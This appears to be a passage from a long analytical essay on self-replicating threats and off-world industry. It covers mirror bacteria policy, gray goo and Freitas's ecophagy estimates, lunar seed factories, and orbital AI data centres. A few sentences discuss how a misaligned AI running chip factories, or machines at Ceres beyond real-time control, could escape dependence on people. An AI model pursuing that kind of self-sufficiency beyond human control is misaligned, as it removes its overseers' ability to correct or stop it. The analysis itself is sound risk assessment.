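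There is more agreement that mirror life isn't close. Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to make it is at least a decade away, and two of them, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. The British roundtable reported some consensus that it is "at least decades" away, but did not rule out a breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* warned in October 2026 that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing it closer.

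### What scientific bodies have decided

Scientists warned about mirror life in the journal *Science* as early as 1992, but funders kept treating it as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Ireland reports that such projects have since shrunk or ended, and that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

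UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. A statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, opposed creating it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have refused to fund work aimed at creating it. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

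In February 2026 WHO judged that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and would bring few benefits. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails "well before mirror life becomes possible". RAND's *Mirror Life* (July 2026) treats prevention as the only reliable defence, because once someone made a mirror organism, knowledge of how to do it could spread quickly.

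All of these are recommendations or funding rules. No moratorium existed when Ireland wrote in February, and no body that can bind governments seems to have imposed one since. Most of the proposals would not restrict useful mirror molecules, because chemists can make these without an organism and some may become long-lasting drugs.

### Drexler's omnivorous machines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, molecular machines that build things by placing reactive molecules precisely. Assemblers that could build more assemblers might outcompete natural organisms. Artificial plants with inedible leaves as efficient as solar cells would crowd out real plants, and tough artificial bacteria would spread on the wind and turn the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this scenario "gray goo".

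The energy needed to make solar panels weakens Drexler's comparison with solar cells. A solar panel captures far more of the light that reaches it than a leaf does, but today's panels take roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Duckweed can double in two or three days. An artificial plant would have to be more efficient than a leaf and need much less energy to build than a solar panel before it could take over a pond.

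The broader claim that design could beat evolution is more plausible. Evolution can reach only designs whose intermediate stages all work, which rules out mirror bacteria, for example. But a design that evolution can't reach isn't necessarily better.

### How fast could they eat the biosphere?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to quantify Drexler's warning, starting with what such machines would consume. Drexler's designs contain a lot of carbon, which makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only about 0.03% of the rock in Earth's crust. Living matter also stores energy, while ordinary rock has almost none that a tiny machine could use. Freitas therefore expected living things to be "a valuable ore" for the machines.

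If nothing slowed them down, their total mass would grow exponentially. The time to grow from a starting mass M₀ to a final mass M is

t = τ ln(M / M₀)

where τ is the replication time. Freitas took about 100 seconds as a reasonable minimum for τ. He estimated the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, with enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. A single machine of 70 million atoms would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. The logarithm comes to about 76, so the machines could consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

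They could not travel that fast. The wind would take about a month to spread them across the planet from one starting point, although releasing them at many sites could shorten this a great deal. They might also run short of sulphur. Drexler's designs use so much of it that waiting for more could slow replication by a factor of up to 41, unless a designer found a way to use less.

Waste heat, Freitas argued, would limit their speed more tightly. If the machines give off heat E during their last doubling, and the planet's average temperature must not exceed T, the doubling takes at least

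t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

where R is Earth's radius and P is the sunlight that the planet absorbs. The first term in the brackets is the Stefan–Boltzmann law again, with the whole Earth as the radiator. Freitas assumed 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, which gives E = 5 × 10²³ joules. If the planet may warm by only 4°C, the last doubling takes about 20 months. If its average temperature may reach 27°C, it takes about four months, and if the machines don't mind bringing the oceans to the edge of boiling, 12 days.

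The 20 months look too long, even on Freitas's own figures. He also estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, so the 20-month estimate implies that the machines would give off five times as much heat as their food contains. Sunlight can't account for the difference, because the formula already includes it. If the machines released only 10²³ joules, the last doubling could happen in about four months within the same 4°C limit.

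Either way, Freitas concluded that monitoring could catch the machines early. In his 27°C case, heat starts to limit their growth when they have converted only about 0.001% of living matter, and the next 17 doublings take about seven months. But a single machine surrounded by food could multiply to that stage in under two hours. Defenders would have months to respond only if the machines slowed down to keep cool, which they would do if they were designed to stay hidden or stopped working when hot.

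The computer scientist Hal Finney raised a version of this objection within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a vague debate. But in a passage that Lorrey (2000) quotes in a reply, Finney wrote that the 20-month scenario "just doesn't make sense" because the goo could not avoid detection forever, and that faster, hotter growth was more plausible.

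Detecting the machines also wouldn't guarantee that they could be stopped. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, thought that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They also noted that real replicators wear out, so their numbers would grow more slowly than the rate given by the formula for machines that last forever. Freitas estimated that slow replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to outpace its regrowth.

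### Smalley's objection

All these calculations hold only if someone can build an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought nobody could. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about whether assemblers are possible.

Smalley had earlier objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction atom by atom. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they held would bond to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and enzymes and ribosomes show that molecular machines can do precise chemistry without fingers.

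Smalley then argued that assemblers that work like enzymes would need water, and so couldn't make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern technology, while assemblers that work without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knows. Drexler chose to do without water, and described desktop factories in which conveyors and positioning devices would hold molecules in place, so that unwanted reactions would rarely happen. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler could rely on very few reactions.

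Smalley overstated the need for water. By the 1980s, chemists had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. The New Atlantis (2004) said that no critic had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. But Drexler was the one proposing a new kind of machine, and more than 20 years after the exchange, nobody has built one that can copy itself. Showing that an assembler breaks no law of physics is much easier than finding the thousands of reliable reactions it would need.

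Even if Drexler was right, the result might not be gray goo. He told Smalley that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A machine that runs on purified chemicals in a box is much easier to design than one that can digest plants and insects, and Freitas thought the second kind was very unlikely to arise by accident, so someone would have to develop it deliberately over a long time.

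Smalley's objection doesn't apply to synthetic organisms, however. He argued that a replicator working in water could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", but a mirror bacterium wouldn't need to make anything more.

### Where these replicators would live

Earth is the best place in the Solar System for both kinds of replicator. Some asteroids contain plenty of carbon and ice, but they have no warm liquid water and no oxygen to burn food. Freitas calculated that burning the entire biosphere would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so machines that ate the biosphere would not run out of oxygen. The separation claim fails for these replicators because they would have no reason to leave Earth and couldn't live in most of the places where Tipler expects machines to go.

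Machines that consumed living things for energy might eventually need to leave Earth, but by then it would be too late to save people. By Freitas's figures, the living matter on a square metre of land stores about as much energy as ten days of bright sunshine. Once the machines had consumed it, they would have to run on sunlight, which is more plentiful in space.

The home-advantage claim also fails here because it assumes that machines cope badly with air, water and mud, and bacteria already live in all three. People would still have the advantage of being able to plan, which would be most useful before anyone built such an organism or machine.

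Mirror bacteria are hypothetical, but they would need no new physics. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will manage to build a cell and how well a mirror cell would feed and spread. Omnivorous microscopic machines are far more speculative, because they would need a chemistry that nobody has demonstrated and a designer determined to misuse it. Neither would have to be intelligent, and neither would be limited by the shortage of chips and repair workers that holds robots back. Mirror bacteria would also leave machines largely unharmed, although an AI that was not yet self-sufficient would lose the people who keep it running.

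## How could machine industry start and grow off Earth?

Unlike mirror bacteria, robots might have a reason to leave Earth, but to multiply elsewhere they would need mines, refineries and factories, and no rocket can carry a whole industry. Engineers have therefore tried to design a seed factory, a small set of machines that could land somewhere and build a larger industry from local material. The two best-known designs are from NASA teams. One involves landing a nearly complete factory and copying it, while the other involves landing a few machines that can't copy themselves and improving them over several generations.

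### A hundred tonnes on the Moon

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a lunar factory that would build copies of itself from Moon soil. A team designed it during a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980.

The seed would weigh 100 tonnes. After landing, its robots would put up a small solar array and level the ground. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into slabs for a floor. On this floor, the robots would unpack a chemical plant that separates soil into useful elements, a workshop that casts and cuts parts, and an assembly line that turns the parts into machines. Solar cells on a light frame would cover the whole site, 120 metres across. The factory would then spread outwards, or build a second seed and send it elsewhere.

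The team's estimates were loose. The seed's parts total 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The team called the one-year copying time a "strawman", a figure to start from. That year counts only working time, and the team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night.

Others have proposed smaller seeds. A workshop group described in the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* imagined 37 tonnes of equipment that could copy its main units in 90 days. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, suggests landing a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself.

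The 1980 team wanted to develop the technology in four stages, starting on Earth. In the first, a robot would assemble a duplicate of itself from finished parts and copy its program into it. The duplicate would then have to pass what the team called the fertility test by doing the same. In the second stage, the robot would also build other products. In the third, it would get only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and in the fourth, only soil and rock. The team thought work on a simple laboratory version could begin immediately. As of 2026, robots like MIT's are still in the first stage.

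### Starting with worse machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a cheaper approach, first published in 2013. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and has three humanoid robots, five small excavators, eight 3D printers, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, and a power station. It takes in 20 kilograms of soil an hour and makes 4 kilograms of parts.

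These machines can't copy themselves. They build a worse second generation, which is made of crude alloys and has to be 2.5 times as heavy. People on Earth control the robots remotely and keep sending electronics. Each later generation makes better materials and a larger share of its own electronics, reaching 90% in the third generation and 100% in the sixth. Metzger and colleagues compare this to advancing from the machinery of the 1700s to that of the 2000s within a few decades.

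The amount of equipment on the Moon depends heavily on how fast the machines work. If they work at half their maximum rate, the Moon has 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots after about 20 years, with a total of 12 tonnes landed from Earth. At the full rate, the Moon could have up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots, with 41 tonnes landed from Earth.

Several assumptions drive these results:

- The site is near a pole, where the Sun shines about 70% of the time. At 40%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten.
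- Each printer produces half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial printers then managed 0.10 to 0.15, and at that speed a generation could take ten years. The authors suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts.
- The robots assemble quickly. If they are three times slower, Earth has to land about 83 tonnes, or the whole process takes another six to eight years.
- Robots become steadily more independent. The paper borrows Moravec's scale of animal minds, with robots as capable as lizards by 2020 and as mice by 2030.

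Printing speed matters even more than the paper suggests. A 300-kilogram printer that prints 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time needs almost six months to print its own mass, not the roughly three months given in the paper.

The assumption about AI has held up fairly well, at least for reasoning, where language models are far ahead of a mouse. Chips are a bigger problem. The robots are supposed to have built lithography machines and be making all their own chips by the fifth generation. The model treats the percentages for electronics as targets, without calculating whether the machines could meet them. Metzger and colleagues expect that robots will one day build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. But these machines are hard to build on Earth, and one of ASML's most advanced weighs at least 150 tonnes, about as much as all the equipment in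 the smaller scenario.

Metzger and colleagues reply that early lunar chips could be much cruder than Earth's. Such chips would probably be good enough for pumps and furnaces, but by then the robots also have to run themselves. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

### Why the last few per cent matter

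Suppose the 100-tonne seed works and its mass doubles every year. After 20 doublings it has grown to

100 × 2²⁰ ≈ 105 million tonnes.

On the 1980 team's schedule, this would take about 40 years rather than 20, plus two years for setup. Even at its fastest, China's industry took six or seven years to double, and at that rate 20 doublings would take well over a century.

If the machines must import a fixed share of their mass from Earth, imports grow as fast as the industry does. The last column below is for an industry that stops growing after 20 doublings and whose imported parts last ten years.

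| Share imported | Total imports | Imports in the last doubling | Replacements each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million tonnes | 5 million tonnes | 1 million tonnes |
| 1% | 1 million tonnes | 500,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| 0.1% | 100,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| 0.01% | 10,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one tonne near the Moon's poles requires launching about four into low Earth orbit, so landing a million tonnes would require launching four million. At $1,500 a kilogram, the lowest price they expected for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, that would cost $6 trillion. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says 1 Million Optimus Robots, 1 GW of Solar* (2026) reports a claim that the launch pads SpaceX is developing could eventually handle over 15,000 Starship flights a year. At 100 tonnes a flight, these could land about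 375,000 tonnes a year on the Moon, which is too little for the last doubling at 1% imports.

Reducing the share of imports delays the supply limit briefly, but the limit disappears only when imports reach zero. An industry that has reached the limit at 10% imports can grow ten times larger if it cuts them to 1%, but if it doubles in size every year, it reaches the new limit in three years and four months. Stockpiling also gives a short delay, because twice the stock is enough for only one more doubling.

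If machines imported only 0.01% of their material from Earth, launch costs would hardly matter. But even machines that imported only their chips would stop growing when the shipments stopped. This is why *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls closure near 100%, meaning that the machines make nearly all their own parts, the most critical issue for self-replication. People would benefit from this dependence only if they controlled the shipments. An AI that already ran the chip factories on Earth could supply the machines itself.

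The last few per cent are hard partly because every machine that makes a part has parts of its own. The 1980 team argued that if making each part requires, on average, one or more new parts, the list never ends. If it requires fewer than one, the list is finite. Suppose a factory starts with N kinds of parts and making each kind requires r new kinds. The full list then has

N / (1 − r)

kinds. If r is 0.5, the list doubles, but if r is 0.99, it grows a hundredfold. Earth's industry shows that the list can be finite. Nobody knew in 1980 how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and nobody seems to know now.

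Rare elements also make the last few per cent hard. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the process recovers, which the team put at 0.93. Lunar soil from the dark plains is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is one-tenth aluminium needs 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms.

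When the team applied this to whole factories, the first 90% of the material required only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Getting all of the material from soil would take almost 3,000 kilograms per kilogram for a factory using the same 84 elements as American industry, but 45 for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements. The team concluded that designers should either get 90 to 95% of the material locally and import the rest, or make the machines from elements that closely match the local soil.

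Getting enough hydrogen for one kilogram of human body would take nearly two tonnes of lunar soil, because bodies are about 10% hydrogen by mass and the soil contains only 55 parts per million. This supports the claim that machines suit the Moon better than people do, at least if the machines are mostly iron and aluminium.

### Where the materials are

The best place to build depends on which materials the machines need most.

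| Place | What it has | What is scarce | Sunlight, compared with Earth orbit | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron, aluminium, silicon, titanium, oxygen | Carbon, nitrogen, hydrogen, copper | The same, but with two-week nights over most of the surface | A few days |
| Near-Earth asteroids | Iron and nickel in some, carbon and water in others | Gravity, and usually some of the elements | Roughly the same | Months to years |
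| Main asteroid belt | Metals, carbon, water | Sunlight | About 13% at Ceres, the largest body there | Years |
| Mercury | Sunlight, rock, some carbon | Water outside polar craters, iron near the surface | Nearly seven times as much | Years |

The Moon is close enough for remote control, since a signal takes about 2.5 seconds to get there and back. Metzger and colleagues point out that ice near its poles contains carbon and nitrogen compounds as well as water, so the Moon has every element industry needs. But the ice is limited, and they want industry to move to the asteroids as soon as possible. The Moon also never had the flowing water that concentrated many of Earth's ores.

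Some near-Earth asteroids take less fuel to reach than the surface of the Moon, but launch opportunities can be years apart. Samples from one of them, Bennu, are nearly 5% carbon, hundreds of times the concentration in lunar soil. Most of these asteroids are small, though. Bennu weighs about 73 million tonnes, less than the seed would weigh after 20 doublings.

The main belt has far more material, but getting there is expensive. Metzger and colleagues would send 72 tonnes of equipment from the Moon in six ships, each weighing 20 tonnes when empty. The trip requires a change in speed of 9.5 kilometres per second, and the exhaust of a hydrogen-oxygen engine leaves at about 4.5. By the rocket equation, a ship must set out weighing

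e^(9.5/4.46) ≈ 8.4

times as much as it does on arrival. The fleet therefore burns about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, nearly 20 tonnes for each tonne of equipment. Metzger and colleagues think the lunar factories could easily make that much from ice.

A radio signal takes roughly half an hour to an hour to reach Ceres and return. Nobody on Earth could control robots there in real time, so the plan relies on machines that can run and expand an industry without people. That independence is useful to an owner but dangerous if the machines are misaligned, and they would gain it at about the same time as the industry reached full closure, the point at which it can make all its own parts.

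Mercury appeals to people who want to build enormous numbers of solar collectors. It is very rich in iron, but most of the iron is in its core, under hundreds of kilometres of rock. By day, the surface gets hot enough to melt lead. MESSENGER, the first spacecraft to orbit the planet, took six and a half years to get there, and no spacecraft has landed on it in working order.

Premise 2 of the separation claim, that most resources lie beyond Earth, is clearly true of total quantities. But no single place off Earth has concentrated ore, plentiful water, carbon and strong sunlight. Metzger and colleagues expect robots to need supply lines between different parts of the Solar System, and a young industry would have to build those before it could use most of these resources.

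### What anyone has made from lunar soil

Researchers have made the most progress with oxygen, which accounts for over 40% of lunar soil by weight. In the 1990s NASA scientists heated Apollo soil samples in hydrogen and extracted 1 to 5% of their weight as oxygen. Metzger's team and its partners field-tested oxygen systems on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. In 2023 a NASA team extracted oxygen from simulated soil in a vacuum chamber, using a laser in place of focused sunlight.

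In 2020 researchers from the University of Glasgow and the British company Metalysis also extracted metal from simulated soil by passing a current through it in molten salt. This removed 96% of the soil's oxygen and left a powder of mixed metal alloys. A factory would still have to separate or refine these alloys to make good parts.

The results for solar cells also come from laboratories on Earth. The space company Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had melted simulated soil, extracted very pure silicon and made working cells from it. A group at the University of Potsdam melted simulated soil into glass and added a thin layer of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. The group reported in 2025 that making cells this way could cut the weight sent from Earth by about 99%. The remaining 1%, which would still come from Earth, is the perovskite that generates the electricity.

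No machine appears to have made anything useful from lunar soil on the Moon. The closest achievement beyond Earth was by an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, which made 122 grams of oxygen from the air of Mars between 2021 and 2023. A NASA drill meant to look for ice near the Moon's south pole landed in March 2025, but its lander fell on its side and the drill never reached the soil.

Plans for lunar industry are still at an early stage. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* summarises a guide to the lunar economy that forecasts mostly one-off government missions until 2030, with a target of 2035 for large-scale manufacturing and self-sufficiency at a later stage. In 2025 NASA hired Blue Origin to land an ice-prospecting rover near the south pole in late 2027. China's Chang'e-8 mission, planned for about 2029, is due to test making bricks from lunar soil. If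 these missions succeed, they will show that machines can find ice and make simple materials, but a seed factory has to do far more.

### A million robots and a gigawatt

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, thinks a self-copying system is much closer. Finviz (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which he predicted that Tesla's Optimus robot would be the first machine to replicate itself in von Neumann's sense, and that it could found a civilisation unaided on any suitable world. In August, according to Benzinga, he said that about a million Optimus robots and a gigawatt of solar power would form a system that could copy itself entirely from local materials on any large enough planet or moon.

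The claim is reasonable in principle, since robots that could do everything people do could also reproduce industry. But a million may be too few. OKdiario's *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)* reports that Musk expects one robot to be about as productive as five people. A million robots would then do the work of five million people, while Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs the work of tens of millions. A lunar industry might need fewer workers, because it could make simpler products and would have no human customers.

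The power supply also looks tight. A gigawatt shared among a million robots is a kilowatt each. Tesla said in 2022 that its prototype used about 500 watts when walking briskly, so robots that kept moving could use half the supply, leaving the rest for furnaces and other equipment. The chipmaker TSMC uses about three gigawatts on average, although it makes far more chips than the robots would need.

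A million robots at about 60 kilograms each would weigh 60,000 tonnes, 600 times as much as NASA's seed, not counting any refineries or machine tools. Robots make up only about 6% of the mass in Metzger's first landing. Musk may expect his robots to make their own tools on arrival, but he doesn't seem to have published a design or a list of parts.

Tesla is only starting to make its Optimus robots in quantity. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla has not said how many it has built at its plant in Fremont, California, and that the first ones go to an internal programme that collects training data. Parolari (2026), in *Elon Musk quiere fabricar un millón de robots Optimus al año*, adds that the robots Tesla is building still don't have the final hand design. Musk wants to make 20,000 a week, or a million in 50 weeks, but says reaching that rate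 will take at least another year.

His timelines have often slipped. In March 2025 he hoped to make 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Fortune (2025), but Tesla's high-volume line started only in October of that year. But Tesla did eventually reach its goal of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, in the summer of 2018, about half a year behind schedule (Fortune, 2026).

Even a million robots delivered on time wouldn't show that they could copy themselves. Musk says output depends on the weakest link in the supply chain, 易 reports, and according to Infobae, Tesla blames the slow start on the lack of a supply chain for humanoid robots. On another planet, the robots would have to provide that supply chain themselves. Tesla does not appear to have shown an Optimus assembling another from finished parts. That is the first of the 1980 team's four stages, and Musk's claim requires the fourth.

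## Is AI computing already moving into space?

A few AI chips have run in orbit, and SpaceX now has permission to launch up to a million satellites carrying more. An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites that carries AI chips, runs on sunlight and cools itself by radiating heat. It is the only current case where we can observe resource pull acting on AI. If sunlight in space is worth the cost of getting there, computing should be among the first industries to move, because its product weighs nothing and a data centre needs little besides chips, power and cooling.

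### What has flown

In November 2025 Starcloud, an American startup, launched an Nvidia H100 chip on a 60-kilogram satellite. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, told IEEE Spectrum that the chip was about 100 times more powerful than any graphics processor previously in orbit. Scripps News reports that the company used the chip to train a small AI model.

Google's test satellite, part of a research effort called Project Suncatcher, followed on 1 October 2026. It is the size of a refrigerator, and its four chips have about the computing power of one server. They run Gemma, a small Google model, for only 15 minutes at a time because cooling is limited. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test" in WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The satellite had answered its first query by the end of the month, according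 to Beals's *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser links between them.

The solar arrays on Google's satellite produce about one kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, so a one-gigawatt site on the ground has as much power as about a million such satellites.

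### A million satellites on paper

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to one million satellites. At least in its rhetoric, SpaceX presents the network as a case of resource pull. In a notice about the application, the FCC (2026) quoted the company's description of it as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star.

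IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists the approval's deadlines. The last column is calculated by simple division and excludes replacement satellites.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Pace needed since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
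| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

Starlink, SpaceX's internet network and by far the largest in orbit, has just over 11,000 satellites after seven years of launches. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, told the FCC that deploying the million satellites SpaceX plans would take more than 220 years (Crisolago, *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites*). That is about 4,500 a year, so Amazon was assuming that launches would not get much faster, while SpaceX is counting on them to do so. Even after completing the network, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 satellites a year, or about 550 a day, if each lasted five years.

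The approval is weak evidence that computing will move, because SpaceX can keep it until late 2033 without putting anything in orbit. It also covers less than the headlines suggested. The satellites would communicate mainly by laser, and TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the FCC approved only the radio frequencies for backup and emergency use. SpaceX wants orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, but it must file a final plan for avoiding debris before using any above 600 kilometres.

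SpaceX has shown a design for its first computing satellite, AI1. It would be wider than a Boeing 747 and supply 120 kilowatts to its computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. A million of these satellites would use 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of average US electricity use.

On 1 December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing system for orbital data centres that it designed with SpaceX. It joins 72 graphics processors and 36 ordinary processors into a single system, as Nvidia's newest rack for data centres on the ground does, but takes up a third of the space. It weighs about 500 kilograms, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy, a Half-Ton AI Supercomputer* (2026). Nvidia gave no launch date, but CNBC reported that SpaceX would launch the system in 2027 (Anews' *Nvidia,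 SpaceX unveil AI computing system for orbital data centers* (2026)). Nvidia leaves the spacecraft, the solar arrays and one of the hardest parts, cooling, to its partners.

Both companies would profit if orbital computing caught on, since one sells chips and the other sells launches. SpaceX was more cautious with investors than with the public. It warned investors that the technology was unproven and might never become commercially viable, according to Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

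### How cheap would launch have to be?

The most useful published comparison comes from Google. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues take the cost of launching a satellite and spread it over the power that the satellite supplies during its life:

launch cost per kilowatt-year = (mass × launch price per kilogram) / (power × years in service)

Their best case is a recent Starlink satellite, which weighs 575 kilograms, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $200 a kilogram, launch comes to

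575 × 200 / (28 × 5) ≈ $820

per kilowatt-year. (Google's figure is $810, from a less rounded estimate of the power.) They compare this with what American data centres pay for electricity.

| | Dollars per kilowatt-year |
|---|---|
| Launch at $3,600/kg, Google's figure for SpaceX's Falcon 9 in 2025 | 14,700 |
| Launch at $300/kg | 1,200 |
| Launch at $200/kg | 810 |
| Electricity on the ground | 570–3,000 |

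SpaceX and others often cite $200 a kilogram as the price below which launch might stop being the main limit on ambitious projects in space. Google's figures suggest that this is only a rough threshold, because launch costs as much per kilowatt-year as the cheapest American electricity at about $140 a kilogram, and as much as the most expensive at about $730. Launch costs much more for satellites that generate less power for their weight, up to $7,500 per kilowatt-year even at $200 a kilogram.

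The comparison also favours orbit because an electricity bill includes the cost of the power station, while the launch figure leaves out the cost of the solar panels, radiators and lasers. Google's team says this is not a full economic analysis. Orbital data centres need cheap launch to compete, but cheap launch alone isn't enough.

Launch currently costs between $1,500 and $2,900 a kilogram, according to Free Press Journal. Google expects it to fall by a fifth each time the total mass that SpaceX has launched doubles. Starting from $1,800 and 400 tonnes, when SpaceX introduced its Falcon Heavy rocket, the price after n doublings is

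1,800 × 0.8ⁿ

and reaches $200 after almost ten doublings. SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, which means about 180 flights a year for ten years by Starship, the very large rocket it is still developing.

SpaceX's prices have not fallen as far as this curve predicts. The company has launched several thousand tonnes since Falcon Heavy's first flight, mostly its own Starlink satellites, which should already have brought the price below $900. A likely reason is that SpaceX has little competition and can charge well above its costs. Google's team mentions estimates that SpaceX's margins are as high as 75%. If so, Starmind could make financial sense years before Suncatcher does, because SpaceX can launch at cost while Google has to pay SpaceX's prices.

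Google's team also estimated those launch costs directly from Starship's published specifications: about $460 a kilogram if SpaceX throws the rocket away each time, $60 or less if it uses every part ten times, and $15 or less if it uses every part a hundred times. The cost therefore depends mostly on reuse, which SpaceX is still working on. After a recent test, arms on the launchpad caught a returning Starship in midair, but its booster had exploded the day before (Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*).

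A second cost analysis, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), estimates that launching a gigawatt of orbital computing would cost $2 billion, which it describes as modest compared with the cost of building a data centre on the ground. The estimate is not fully independent, because it uses the same $200 a kilogram and takes its weight, 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, from a claim by SpaceX's Elon Musk. That is 10 kilograms per kilowatt, about half the figure for the Starlink satellite in Google's best case. At that ratio, an AI1 would have to weigh 1.2 tonnes. If a Kyber Galaxy weighs 500 kilograms, that leaves 700 for everything else on a spacecraft wider than a jumbo jet. Such a spacecraft might be possible, but nobody has built one. At Starlink's weight per kilowatt, launch would cost about $4 billion per gigawatt.

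Either figure is small next to the cost of the chips. A gigawatt AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion, most of it for computing hardware. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion a year, while electricity at Google's prices adds $0.6 to $3 billion a year. Even free power would cut the total by only 5 to 23%. A company spending $50 billion can afford a few billion more for launch, which helps the case for orbit. But when chips are this expensive, anything that makes them less useful can easily cancel out the savings on power.

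### Repair, data links and debris

Repair is the clearest example. On the ground a technician replaces a failed chip, which is cheap and fairly simple. Google's team calls this "obviously impracticable in space" and says the simplest solution is to send spares. Suppose that 5% of the working chips fail each year. After five years 77% still work, and on average over the period about 12% of the original chips are dead. If the chips for a gigawatt cost $35 billion, or $7 billion a year, the dead ones represent a loss of over $800 million a year. That is more than the whole electricity bill at a cheap site on the ground. (The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because most failures come late, when newer chips have made the old ones less valuable.)

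Cooling has a similar effect, because chips that have to stop after 15 minutes waste money even if they never break. Google can probably improve on its first satellite, but Beals told WXXI News that the radiators were among its heaviest parts. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, who calls the million-satellite plan "a fantasy", says there are "basic physical limits" to how fast a satellite can radiate heat away (KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026)). Those limits apply to each square metre of radiator, so a designer can always add more area. An ideal panel at room temperature needs about 145 square metres to radiate 120 kilowatts. The main cooling system on the International Space Station handles about 70 kilowatts. SpaceX has to remove more heat than that from each of a million satellites, at a price that competes with a cooling tower.

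The speed of data links between satellites limits what kind of computing can move into space. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Google's team wants about 10 terabits a second between neighbouring satellites, while commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second. Ordinary data centres have faster equipment, but its receivers need hundreds of times more light than a long-distance satellite link delivers. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so halving the distance quadruples the light that arrives. Google therefore wants to fly 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres across, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. In a laboratory, Google's equipment has sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction over a short distance.

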